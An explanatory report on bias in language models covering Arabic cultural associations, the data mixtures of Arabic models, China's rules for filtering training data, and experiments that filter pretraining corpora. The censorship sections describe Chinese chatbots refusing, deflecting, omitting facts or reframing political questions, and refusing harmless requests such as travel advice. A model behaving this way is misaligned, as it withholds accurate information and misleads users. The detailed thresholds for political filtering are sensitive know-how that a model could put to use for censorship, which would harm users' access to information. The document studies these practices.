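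Western place names, like Comorian ones, have no other meaning in Arabic. Arabic writers spell "Boston" by its sound, and the result is not a word for anything else. In English, Arabic terms have this advantage, so the dish name "makloube" has only one meaning.

Words from Farsi, Urdu and other languages in Arabic script cause the same confusion. The Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, shares its spelling with a Farsi word for weight. First names were less affected, probably because speakers of those languages use many of the same ones.

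The tokenizer can worsen the problem. A common word tends to become a single token, so the model starts from the same representation whether the word means a dish or "flipped". Models did worse on place names that were one token long than on names split into several, especially when the one-token name had another meaning. The effect was strongest in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and has 93,000 Arabic tokens in its vocabulary. Across models, accuracy on one-token entities was highest with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies and fell sharply with very large ones.

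This is awkward for developers, who have good reasons to want a large Arabic vocabulary. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a recent family of Arabic models, states that the tokenizer used for OpenAI's GPT-4 needs an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, while the Jais 3 tokenizer needs 1.86. Fewer tokens make training and use cheaper and let more text fit into a prompt.

The evidence on vocabulary size is also the weakest of the four. Naous and Xu compared finished models, which differ in size, age and training text as well as in vocabulary. Isolating the effect would require training the same model on the same corpus with several tokenizers.

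### What adding or removing documents can repair

Suppose a word occurs a million times in a corpus, 10,000 times as the name of a dish and the rest as an adjective. Doubling the text about the dish would raise the dish's share of the occurrences from 1% to about 2%. Removing Western recipes would not change that share. Removing texts that use the adjective would raise it, but only by taking normal Arabic out of the training data.

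Extra text about the dish would still help somewhat, because the model could learn more contexts where the word means food. Rare entities need more text, and larger models handled ambiguous names better. But choosing different documents can't reduce the number of meanings an Arabic word has, and a developer can't easily change the tokenizer once training has begun.

The peculiarities of Arabic do not fully explain these associations either. *Camellia* (2025) extended the blank-filling test to nine Asian languages, including Korean and Vietnamese, which do not use Arabic script. It found that even where only a local entity fitted, models gave a Western one a higher probability 30 to 40% of the time. Western content in the training text is therefore probably part of the cause, and developers can at least reduce that content.

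Lee and colleagues tried to reduce bias without changing the corpus. They gave a model pairs such as sikhye, a Korean drink, and espresso, in one sentence that mentions Korea and another that doesn't. They trained a small add-on to favour the local drink in the first sentence and treat the two drinks equally in the second. With the same training on Arabic, the four models' bias scores fell from 36–43% to 8–34%, while their scores on neutral sentences stayed between 44 and 56%. Two older methods that aim for equal treatment in every sentence left the Arabic bias scores at 37–49%.

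The models had not seen the test entities during this extra training, so they had learned more than a list of entities. However, the test used the same kind of fill-in sentence as the training, and a model that passes it might still set an Arabic story in a Western-style suburb without being asked to.

### Where Arabic models get their text

Several Gulf institutions have made models specifically for Arabic speakers. Their main difficulty is a shortage of Arabic text, so they have also used English and machine-translated text.

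*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the original Jais, a 13-billion-parameter model from the United Arab Emirates. Its developers collected 72 billion Arabic tokens, of which 18 billion were machine translations of English books and the English Wikipedia. The translated Wikipedia was about 17 times as large as the Arabic Wikipedia. They then repeated the Arabic text 1.6 times and added twice as much English.

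Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024), in *ALLaM*, used far more translation to train a model for Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority. Half of its 540 billion Arabic tokens were translated from English, including all of its Arabic scientific text. The team built three versions on Llama 2 and trained another from scratch, starting with four trillion tokens of English. Text originally written in Arabic therefore makes up only about 5% of that last version's training data.

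The Jais 3 family starts instead from the finished K2 Horizon models, which had already been trained on up to 22 trillion tokens. The table compares the data mixture used in its continued pretraining with the mixtures for Jais and the Llama-based versions of ALLaM.

| Model | Originally Arabic | Translated or generated Arabic | English, code and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais, 2023 | 22% | 7% | 71% |
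| ALLaM, 2024 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Jais 3, 2026 | about 25% | about 38% | about 37% |

The growth in Arabic training text since 2023 has come almost entirely from translation and generation. The Jais 3 team, for example, used a language model to translate English conversations into Arabic dialects, and turned 30 billion tokens of English web text into Arabizi, the informal Arabic that people type in Latin letters. *Jais 3* explains that there is far less natural Arabic text than the training budget requires.

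Qatar's Fanar was built in a similar way. *Fanar* (2025) describes a corpus of a trillion tokens that includes machine translations to extend the Arabic part. In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 27B on a mixture with about as much English as Arabic. One of their three training runs relied heavily on English educational web pages and Arabic translations of them.

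Machine translation has much the same weakness as the character conversion in Taiwan, because it changes the language of a text but not the culture it describes. A translated American novel can teach a model Arabic grammar, but its characters are still called John and Mary and order beer. Bari and colleagues found that adding translated text made training more stable and helped the model keep its English, but that comparison did not measure cultural associations. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the translated text and one with original Arabic text in its place, and evaluate both on CAMeL.

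Filters can also remove some of the most distinctively Arab text. *Jais 3* reports that a filter requiring a minimum share of alphabetic characters, set too high for Arabic, rejected 54.4% of a sample of classical and religious prose. Lowering the threshold cut this to 9.6%. A list of obscene words also caught words such as *zabūn* ("customer"), and correcting it recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents it had removed. Fanar's developers used small models trained on Arabic Wikipedia to recognize poor text, which may favor text resembling Wikipedia, the corpus that Naous and colleagues found most Western.

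### Cultural tests of Arabic models

Training on more Arabic has not reliably improved models' grasp of Arab customs. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, each in Modern Standard Arabic and in the local dialect. The models had to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three, so guessing would score 33%. In the last column, the prompt also named the region and country.

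| Model | Standard Arabic (%) | Dialect (%) | Standard Arabic, place named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| SILMA 9B | 78.3 | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| Jais 2 8B | 74.0 | 71.0 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 | 60.9 | 71.0 |
| ALLaM 7B | 41.8 | 39.8 | 50.6 |
| Fanar 9B | 39.1 | 35.0 | 61.8 |

SILMA and Jais 2 were made for Arabic, and both outscored Google's general-purpose Gemma 2. But ALLaM and Fanar scored far below it, even though Fanar 9B is Gemma 2 9B with further training. The low scores probably understate the knowledge in these two models. The instructions were in English, and Fanar scored almost 23 points higher when the prompt named the country, which suggests that it had some of the knowledge but did not use it.

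GPT-5's lead shows that a large general model can know a lot about Arab customs. Part of the lead could come from the test itself, because an OpenAI model drafted the conversations before native speakers rewrote them. The multiple-choice format also prompts models for the Arab answer, so a model may choose it correctly and still default to a Western dish when someone asks for dinner ideas.

Other tests show smaller signs of progress. On ACVA, a set of true-or-false statements about Arab culture, Fanar's score rose from 79.7% to 82.7% between its two generations, while the model grew from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters. *Jais 2* (2026) reports strong results in poetry, religion, cuisine and dream interpretation.

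The people and programs that grade such tests also introduce errors. Taylor and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had experts grade answers about Egyptian and Iraqi culture. The two groups of experts differed so much in leniency that the researchers could not attribute the gap in scores between the countries to the models alone. Language models used as graders failed most often on questions that needed a native speaker's judgment. The Jais 3 team checked 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed 5.3% of the questions as flawed, including one about Arab customs with three equally plausible answers.

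### "Arab" and "Western" as fixed categories

CAMeL labels a hoodie as Western and a dishdasha, a long robe, as Arab, though many people in Cairo wear hoodies. The category "Arab" also covers 22 countries and several religions, so it includes Christians in Beirut, who may well drink beer after prayer.

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) make this objection to the whole field. They surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality as a stand-in for culture, often while admitting that this was too crude. They argue that people create identities as they interact, so a fixed list of a group's habits misses most of what culture is. When researchers mine such habits from online discussion, they mainly collect stereotypes. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) proposes replacing the question "what is culture?" with "when is culture?".

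CAMeL's design partly addresses this objection. Its 250 Arab sentences each contain a cue, and lasagna is a poor completion for a sentence about "my Arab cooking" regardless of where the boundary between cultures is drawn. The objection is stronger for the neutral sentences, where Naous and colleagues largely accept it. They write that the right default depends on the user, since an Arabic speaker living abroad may prefer the local culture. Lee and colleagues' method is a rough attempt to answer "when is culture?", although it treats a cue as either present or absent.

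Another reply is to use finer categories. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses data from 13 countries because Arab countries share a language and much history but keep distinct customs. The distinctions affect results. In Al Kautsar and colleagues' test, Hala, another Arabic model, scored 83% on customs that several countries share and 71% on those specific to one. But national categories still hide differences between a village and a capital, or between generations. Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, localization, which means making a system work for a particular group of users without claiming that it understands their culture.

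The objection barely affects Naous and Xu's account of ambiguous words, because whether a town is in Morocco and whether a model recognizes its name don't depend on one's view of Arab identity.

The worry about stereotypes is harder to dismiss because CAMeL found evidence of them. When the researchers asked models in Arabic for stories, characters with Arab names were often born into "a poor and modest family", while the word "wealthy" was more common in stories about characters with Western names. The blank-filling test rewards a model for strongly associating Arab cues with Arab things, but in these stories the association between Arab names and poverty is the problem. A developer who trained only for a low bias score could end up with a model that chooses the right food for Arab characters but still portrays them as poor.

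Someone also has to decide which associations are right. For Fanar's post-training, Abbas and colleagues sorted answers that users had flagged into themes such as family, religion and "political and regional sensitivities". They then generated culturally "aligned" and "misaligned" answers for each theme and trained the model to prefer the aligned ones. This is fairly harmless for food, but there is no single Arab view on politics to align with. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) describes a regional safety dataset whose makers noted that the appropriate response can depend on whether one takes a government's viewpoint or its opponents'. When a national institute decides which answer to such a question is "Arab", it is choosing between those viewpoints.

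## China's rules for filtering training data

The Chinese state decides which answers to political questions are acceptable and requires developers to filter their training data accordingly. Its rules specify how much unwanted text may remain in a corpus, how to measure it, and how often the finished chatbot must refuse a question. These figures are useful to anyone planning a political filter, whatever its aim, because developers elsewhere rarely publish theirs.

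### From the Interim Measures to a national standard

The government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

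The Measures also require training data to come from "lawful sources". Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) interprets this as excluding anything the Chinese authorities censor. But the phrase doesn't specify how to find such text among millions of web pages, or how much of it a dataset may contain. The South China Morning Post opinion article *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown* says the government softened several provisions on training data after its April draft.

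TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told developers in its 2023 draft of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* to blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was "illegal and unhealthy". TC260 published the final version, a technical document known as TC260-003, on February 29, 2024, and kept the 5% limit.

A national standard with rules for filtering training data, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, consultation on the standard began on May 23, 2024, and it was adopted on April 25, 2025 and took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the text of the standard, lists among its drafters a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies that have to filter their data, including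 Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

Compliance with *GB/T 45654-2025* is formally voluntary. The T stands for the Chinese word for "recommended", and a commercial catalogue lists the standard as valid and recommended. But a developer needs the regulator's approval to launch, and the standard describes the evidence to submit. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected the standard to become binding in practice for this reason. Developers run the tests themselves, but the authorities also test each model before approving it.

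The standard's text is somewhat looser than that of TC260-003. It moves most of the pass rates from the main text to an appendix of reference methods, and its rules on data sources omit a sentence that barred developers from training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws. TC260-003 also required anyone building a service on a third party's foundation model to choose a registered one, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models such as Llama. Bit Wise notes that the 2024 draft dropped this requirement.

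### What counts as unwanted

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group contains eight that the standard classes as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the "national image", terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. The second contains nine kinds of discrimination, such as by gender, age or region. The others cover five commercial violations, seven violations of people's rights, such as privacy, and two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive fields such as medicine. Text with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups counts as "illegal and unhealthy".

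The official rationale is that China urgently needs a safety baseline because generative AI, though convenient, brings many new security risks. Much of the list would be uncontroversial in other countries. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) similarly describes the regulator's current campaign as a defence against fabricated news, impersonation and harm to children, with the "healthy and orderly development" of AI as a parallel goal.

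Critics object that the same list treats political criticism as a safety problem. The American research centre CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a companion standard on data annotation, notes that this definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. As an example of the result, Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave no information when the group asked about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention.

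The standard's details support the critics' view of its priorities. Developers need at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for privacy or copyright. The questions a model must refuse also cover only the first two groups. "Harming the national image" is an especially broad category, because an accurate report of a massacre can harm a country's image. The list has a separate entry for false information, so a text doesn't have to be false to count as unwanted.

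### The procedure step by step

A developer takes a random sample from each proposed source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the sources again and discards any that exceed the same limit. The standard also calls for several sources in every language and a "reasonable" combination of domestic and foreign data, with Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counted as foreign.

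Next, the developer filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 entries, and the developer should update it at least once a week. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500 entries, so developers choose how to distribute most of the list. Classifiers should cover all 31 risks.

The developer then tests the filtered data and the finished model. The main thresholds are these:

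| Stage | What the developer examines | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% unwanted |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
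| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row means a developer cannot simply block political questions. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The developer therefore has to teach the model an acceptable way to discuss the political system, within the limits set by the 31 risks.

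### What a 96% pass rate allows

The human check is statistically sound. If 4% of a corpus is unwanted, the usual 95% margin of error for a sample of 4,000 is

1.96 · √(0.96 · 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

A corpus passes if no more than 160 of the 4,000 sampled items are unwanted. A corpus with 4% unwanted text would pass about half the time, one with 4.6% about one time in 25, and one with 5% almost never. The sample is large enough to enforce the limit, but the limit allows a lot of unwanted text. Four percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, the open corpus that researchers searched for state-coordinated media, would be about 7.6 million documents.

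In that corpus, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media. Chinese regulators don't object to such text, but a developer in Taiwan might, and could use the same procedure to try to remove it. A sample of 4,000 documents would contain about 66 matching documents, below the 160 allowed, so the corpus would pass without any filtering. It would also pass the software check, which allows 2%, if the software counted accurately.

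An overall pass rate also averages over every subject. If documents about politics made up 3% of a corpus, all of them could be unwanted and the corpus would still pass the human check. A more demanding test would separately sample the documents on each sensitive topic.

The software check is also unreliable when a developer tests a corpus with the same classifier that filtered it. If the developer removed every flagged document, the corpus will score 100%, even if the classifier missed much of the unwanted text. Using different software for the test would help, but then a corpus that should pass could fail. For example, a checker with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 2.5% of a corpus with 1.64% unwanted text (0.9 × 1.64 + 0.01 × 98.36). The human check is better evidence, although people can also disagree about what harms the national image.

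The 5% rule for sources changes the makeup of the corpus more than it reduces the amount of unwanted text. If every source were right at the limit, a filter that removed 21% of the unwanted text and nothing else would cut the unwanted share of the corpus to 4%, and one that removed 61% would cut it to 2%. But if 6% of the articles on a foreign newspaper's site are unwanted, the rule makes the developer drop the other 94% too, including the sports reports and recipes. The standard also doesn't set a sample size. If a developer checked only 100 items per source, a source with 8% unwanted text would pass about 18% of the time.

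These thresholds are minimums, and the standard still calls for developers to filter all their data. A cautious company may remove far more than it must to pass. But the pass rates show that regulators are prepared to accept a corpus that is far from clean.

### What developers have asked for

Companies want even more freedom over training data and have offered tighter control of answers in return. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba argued that "excessive control at the input end should be avoided" to leave room for technical development. It wanted risks other than those to national security, personal data and trade secrets handled mainly by restricting outputs. High-quality Chinese text is scarce, so every filter removes material that companies would like to use.

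Employees who spoke to the Financial Times in 2024 described a similar trade-off. PC Gamer's *China is dispatching crack teams of AI interrogators* quotes one of them, who worked at a Beijing company, calling the underlying models "very, very uninhibited". The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that some companies had built systems to replace problematic answers in real time. The government was also supplying datasets consistent with socialist values, but these were too small to train a leading model on their own.

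Passing the official tests could take a lot of work. Euronews (2024) reports that one company's model failed the first round without a clear explanation, then passed later after "guessing and adjusting". NetEase, which sells compliance services, told developers that provincial regulators often wanted better results than the draft standard required. It recommended 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. The higher refusal rate also allows for sampling error. On a sample of 300 questions, a model that refuses exactly 95% of the time fails almost as often as it passes, while one that refuses 97% of the time nearly always passes.

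It is harder to know how strictly companies filter their corpora. Bit Wise cites an anonymous tech worker in Beijing who argues that a company could train on non-compliant data and hide this from the regulator. Chinese lawyers said that the rules on tracing data to its source were hard to enforce. A regulator can question a chatbot, but it has to judge a corpus of trillions of tokens from records and samples.

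The CAC still presses companies about their data. In a report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, it said that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for web crawling. In September 2026, Xinhua reported, citing the CAC, that the makers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of both training data and output. These accounts come from the agency running the campaigns and don't give the amount of text the companies removed.

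### Why filtering the corpus is not enough

A developer could not meet the 95% refusal standard by filtering the corpus alone. Filtering can at best leave a model ignorant of a subject, and an ignorant model tends to make up an answer rather than refuse. To meet the standard, the developer has to teach refusal in post-training or block the question before it reaches the model.

Developers are supposed to update their keywords every week and their test questions every month, but they can't repeat pretraining that often. When a new event becomes sensitive, they can add a name to a blocklist in minutes, but that name may already occur in thousands of harmless documents in the corpus.

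The standard therefore also covers the later stages. It suggests post-training on examples that annotators have labelled for safety, and requires at least one reviewer to approve each example. A draft of the companion standard on annotation would have required such examples to make up at least 30% of all annotations, according to Bit Wise. Once the service is running, the provider must screen users' questions and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the national standard lets each provider set its own.

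In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the controls around the models. They consider it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable text from a corpus of this scale. In March 2025 they asked five services 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times with web search available. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

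| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The services blocked answers at several stages. Some questions never reached the model, including one about Tiananmen Square in 1989, which four of the five services stopped in both forms of Chinese. Sometimes a service searched the web and then declined to answer. Other times it began to display an answer and then replaced it with an error message, much as Yandex's Alice did when asked about Bucha.

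Checks on questions were very consistent, unlike checks on answers. Counting each service and language separately, the services blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of those in all five runs. A program that scans for certain words would likely produce this pattern, since a model phrases its answer differently each time. DeepSeek often blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name.

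A deleted answer is good evidence that the earlier filters did not stop the model from producing objectionable material. The material could have come from a web search, but DeepSeek also deleted answers when it had not searched, so in those cases the model had either learned the material in training or invented it. Doubao's low numbers are harder to interpret because Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks imposed from outside the model, and a model with thorough post-training may seldom write anything that needs blocking.

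These controls also remove harmless answers. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### Refusals, omissions and changed framings

Researchers comparing Chinese and foreign models have mostly counted refusals, which are easy to recognize. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

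Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average. Between 8% and 22% were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models, so the two ranges overlap. Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, including one claiming that no "official information" identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the essential point. An answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall and praised the government for creating a "clean space". Others contained made-up facts, such as a description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

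The different failures probably have different causes. Web pages give a model few examples of declining to answer, so a high refusal rate suggests post-training or an external block. A gap in the corpus would lead a model to invent answers, whether the developer filtered out the text or censors had removed it from the web years earlier. An answer in the government's vocabulary could come from the corpus or from post-training. Pan and Xu did not test these causes separately, and they note that ordinary lack of knowledge can also produce inaccurate answers.

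The researchers tested whether Chinese training text could explain the Chinese models' refusals. If it were the main cause, the models should refuse much less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This evidence against the training-text explanation is weaker than it seems, because what models learn in one language carries over into others. There is better evidence from 30 less sensitive political questions, where the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. A general difference in data or engineering would not easily explain that.

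ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model and has an academic background. Pan and Xu call their study observational and don't claim that it shows the rules caused the difference.

Counting refusals can miss much of a model's censorship, because a model that rarely refuses may still leave out a good deal. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish hard censorship, such as a refusal or error message, from soft censorship, which omits or plays down important facts. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found some censorship in models from all three origins, mostly tailored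 to the provider's domestic audience. Each model usually showed either hard or soft censorship, not both.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found the same problem within a single group of Chinese models. When the models did not comply with a political request, they usually said so in English but more often deflected in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels or hedging heavily without helping. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore understate the control in Chinese, the language in which most of the models' domestic users would encounter it.

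*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) finds a related shift in models that interpret images, which increasingly reframe sensitive material instead of refusing to discuss it. The limit on refusals gives developers a reason to make this change, but the limit alone doesn't show that it caused the change. Reframing makes the control harder to notice, because users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing.

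Developers who download a Chinese model and run it themselves avoid the online service's input checks and answer deletion, but they keep whatever the model learned in pretraining or post-training. The image-model paper cites earlier work, R1dacted, that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model itself and not only to the company's service. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market still gave answers that followed the Chinese government's political line.

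## Experiments that filter a corpus before training

China's regulators limit how much unwanted text a corpus may contain, but outsiders can't see what the filtering does to a model, because companies don't release an unfiltered version for comparison. Several research teams have made that comparison with smaller models, training the same kind of model from scratch on a corpus with and without certain documents and testing both versions. They removed text about a hazardous branch of science, text about medicine, or low-quality web pages, so none of them measured framing transfer directly. Their results do give figures for what a filter can remove, what else the model loses, and how much the filter's mistakes matter.

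### Keeping a model ignorant of one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning a narrow area of biology that someone could misuse. Their filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers that experts had chosen. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the corpus. A classifier then selects which of the other 8% to remove.

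The keyword search takes hardly any computation and the classifier reads few documents, so the whole procedure needed 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went to generating extra training examples for the classifier. Running the classifier over the corpus took about 0.25% of the computation used to train the model.

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, mostly from English web pages. For some versions they used both stages of the filter, and for others they used only the keyword list, removing every document that contained two of its terms. The table shows the results of two tests on the hazardous subject and the average of four general tests. In the first test, the model chose from four answers. In the second, the researchers presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. Guessing would score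 25% on both.

| Filter | Hazardous subject, multiple choice (%) | Hazardous subject, answers scored separately (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they stayed about ten points above chance, even though the team had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Some of those points may reflect skill at multiple choice, and some may reflect real knowledge. Filtering barely changed the general scores. Most of the apparent gain from the two-stage filter came from a single reading test, so that gain is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

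The keyword list had a recall of 98%, but only 44% of the documents it flagged in a test set were hazardous. The test set was difficult because many of its acceptable documents were about ordinary biology. In the real corpus, the list alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The share was 0.9% when the team instead let the classifier remove only documents it rated as more likely hazardous than not. Although the keyword list removed about nine times as many documents, scores on the general tests hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the extra removal may have affected the models in ways that standard tests don't cover.

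They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject and then received post-training to suppress it. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the suppression, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. Anyone who adapts another developer's model can therefore bring back suppressed knowledge through harmless further training. The researchers concede, though, that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and they expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good text on the subject than finding computing power.

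### Information supplied after training

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered about as well as a model that had been trained on the subject. A post-training method that scrambles the model's processing of such text prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the abstracts.

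If a developer removed every page of Russian state media from a chatbot's training corpus, the chatbot could still find a page from the Pravda network through web search and repeat its claims. It might also be less able to recognize those claims as known falsehoods, because the filter could have removed articles that quote and debunk them.

Besides withholding information, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This didn't lower the scores on the hazardous subject any further, and often raised them. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers made models more familiar with the subject but contradicted one another too much to teach a coherent false belief. State-coordinated media avoid this problem because hundreds of newspapers print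 the same phrases. A developer who hopes to balance such text by generating articles with the opposite slant should probably make them consistent as well as numerous.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document-level filter must keep or discard a whole article, even if only one paragraph is bad. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They wanted models that knew little medicine but were otherwise normal, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their classifier labels each token as medical or not. In one version of the method, the training software ignores the medical tokens when it calculates the loss. In the other, it also replaces them with a marker so that the model never sees them.

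The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the effect of filtering by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. By this measure, replacing medical tokens made the largest model's training on medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, while removing whole documents made it about 30 times less efficient. Both effects grew with model size. When the two methods left models equally poor at predicting medical text, filtering tokens did less damage to performance in biology, a neighbouring subject.

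A developer who prefers "riots" to "uprising" could use this method to keep every article and exclude only the word "uprising" from the loss. The word would still appear in the model's context, but the model would not be trained to predict it. Text by critics who quote an official term would also stay in the corpus, which avoids one problem with keyword filters. The method would do much less about stance, which no single token expresses.

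When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter considerably less effective, while further increases did less additional harm. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove anything remotely suspicious and trained a larger model, but this also made the model worse at everything else. They don't know whether the benefit of filtering continues at much larger scales, where a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

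Their refusal experiments are relevant to the Chinese rules, which require a chatbot to refuse some political questions and answer others. After training on sample refusals, the models that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing much else. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If the same holds for politics, a model that has seen little political text could learn to refuse political questions in general, but not to tell approved questions about the political system from forbidden ones.

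### When the unfiltered corpus wins

Every filter also removes useful text. Mohri and colleagues tried to measure the effect of losing that text, using a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which had only about 14 million tokens. They trained models of several sizes on each version, with training ranging from a short run to many passes over the same text, then measured the loss on three collections of cleaner English text.

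At first, a model trained on filtered text improves faster, because it isn't trained on spam and page menus. But the filtered set is small, so after enough passes the model has learned most of what it can from it, and its loss stops falling. A model trained on everything starts with a higher loss but has more to learn from, so its loss keeps falling for longer. If the models are large enough, its loss eventually drops below that of the model trained on filtered text. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to beat those trained on most of the five filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, it beat all five, and larger models did so earlier.

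Because the strictest filter was at a disadvantage with only 14 million tokens, the team gave it 100 million tokens of text selected just as strictly. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. A model with 330 million parameters also did better when the team deliberately added up to several times as much text with the words of each document in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

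Only 28% of the tokens in the sample passed the filter for English, yet models trained on the whole sample predicted English better than models trained on that 28%. The filter probably missed some English text in the rest. The result still gives developers a reason to keep text in other languages, along with whatever framings it contains.

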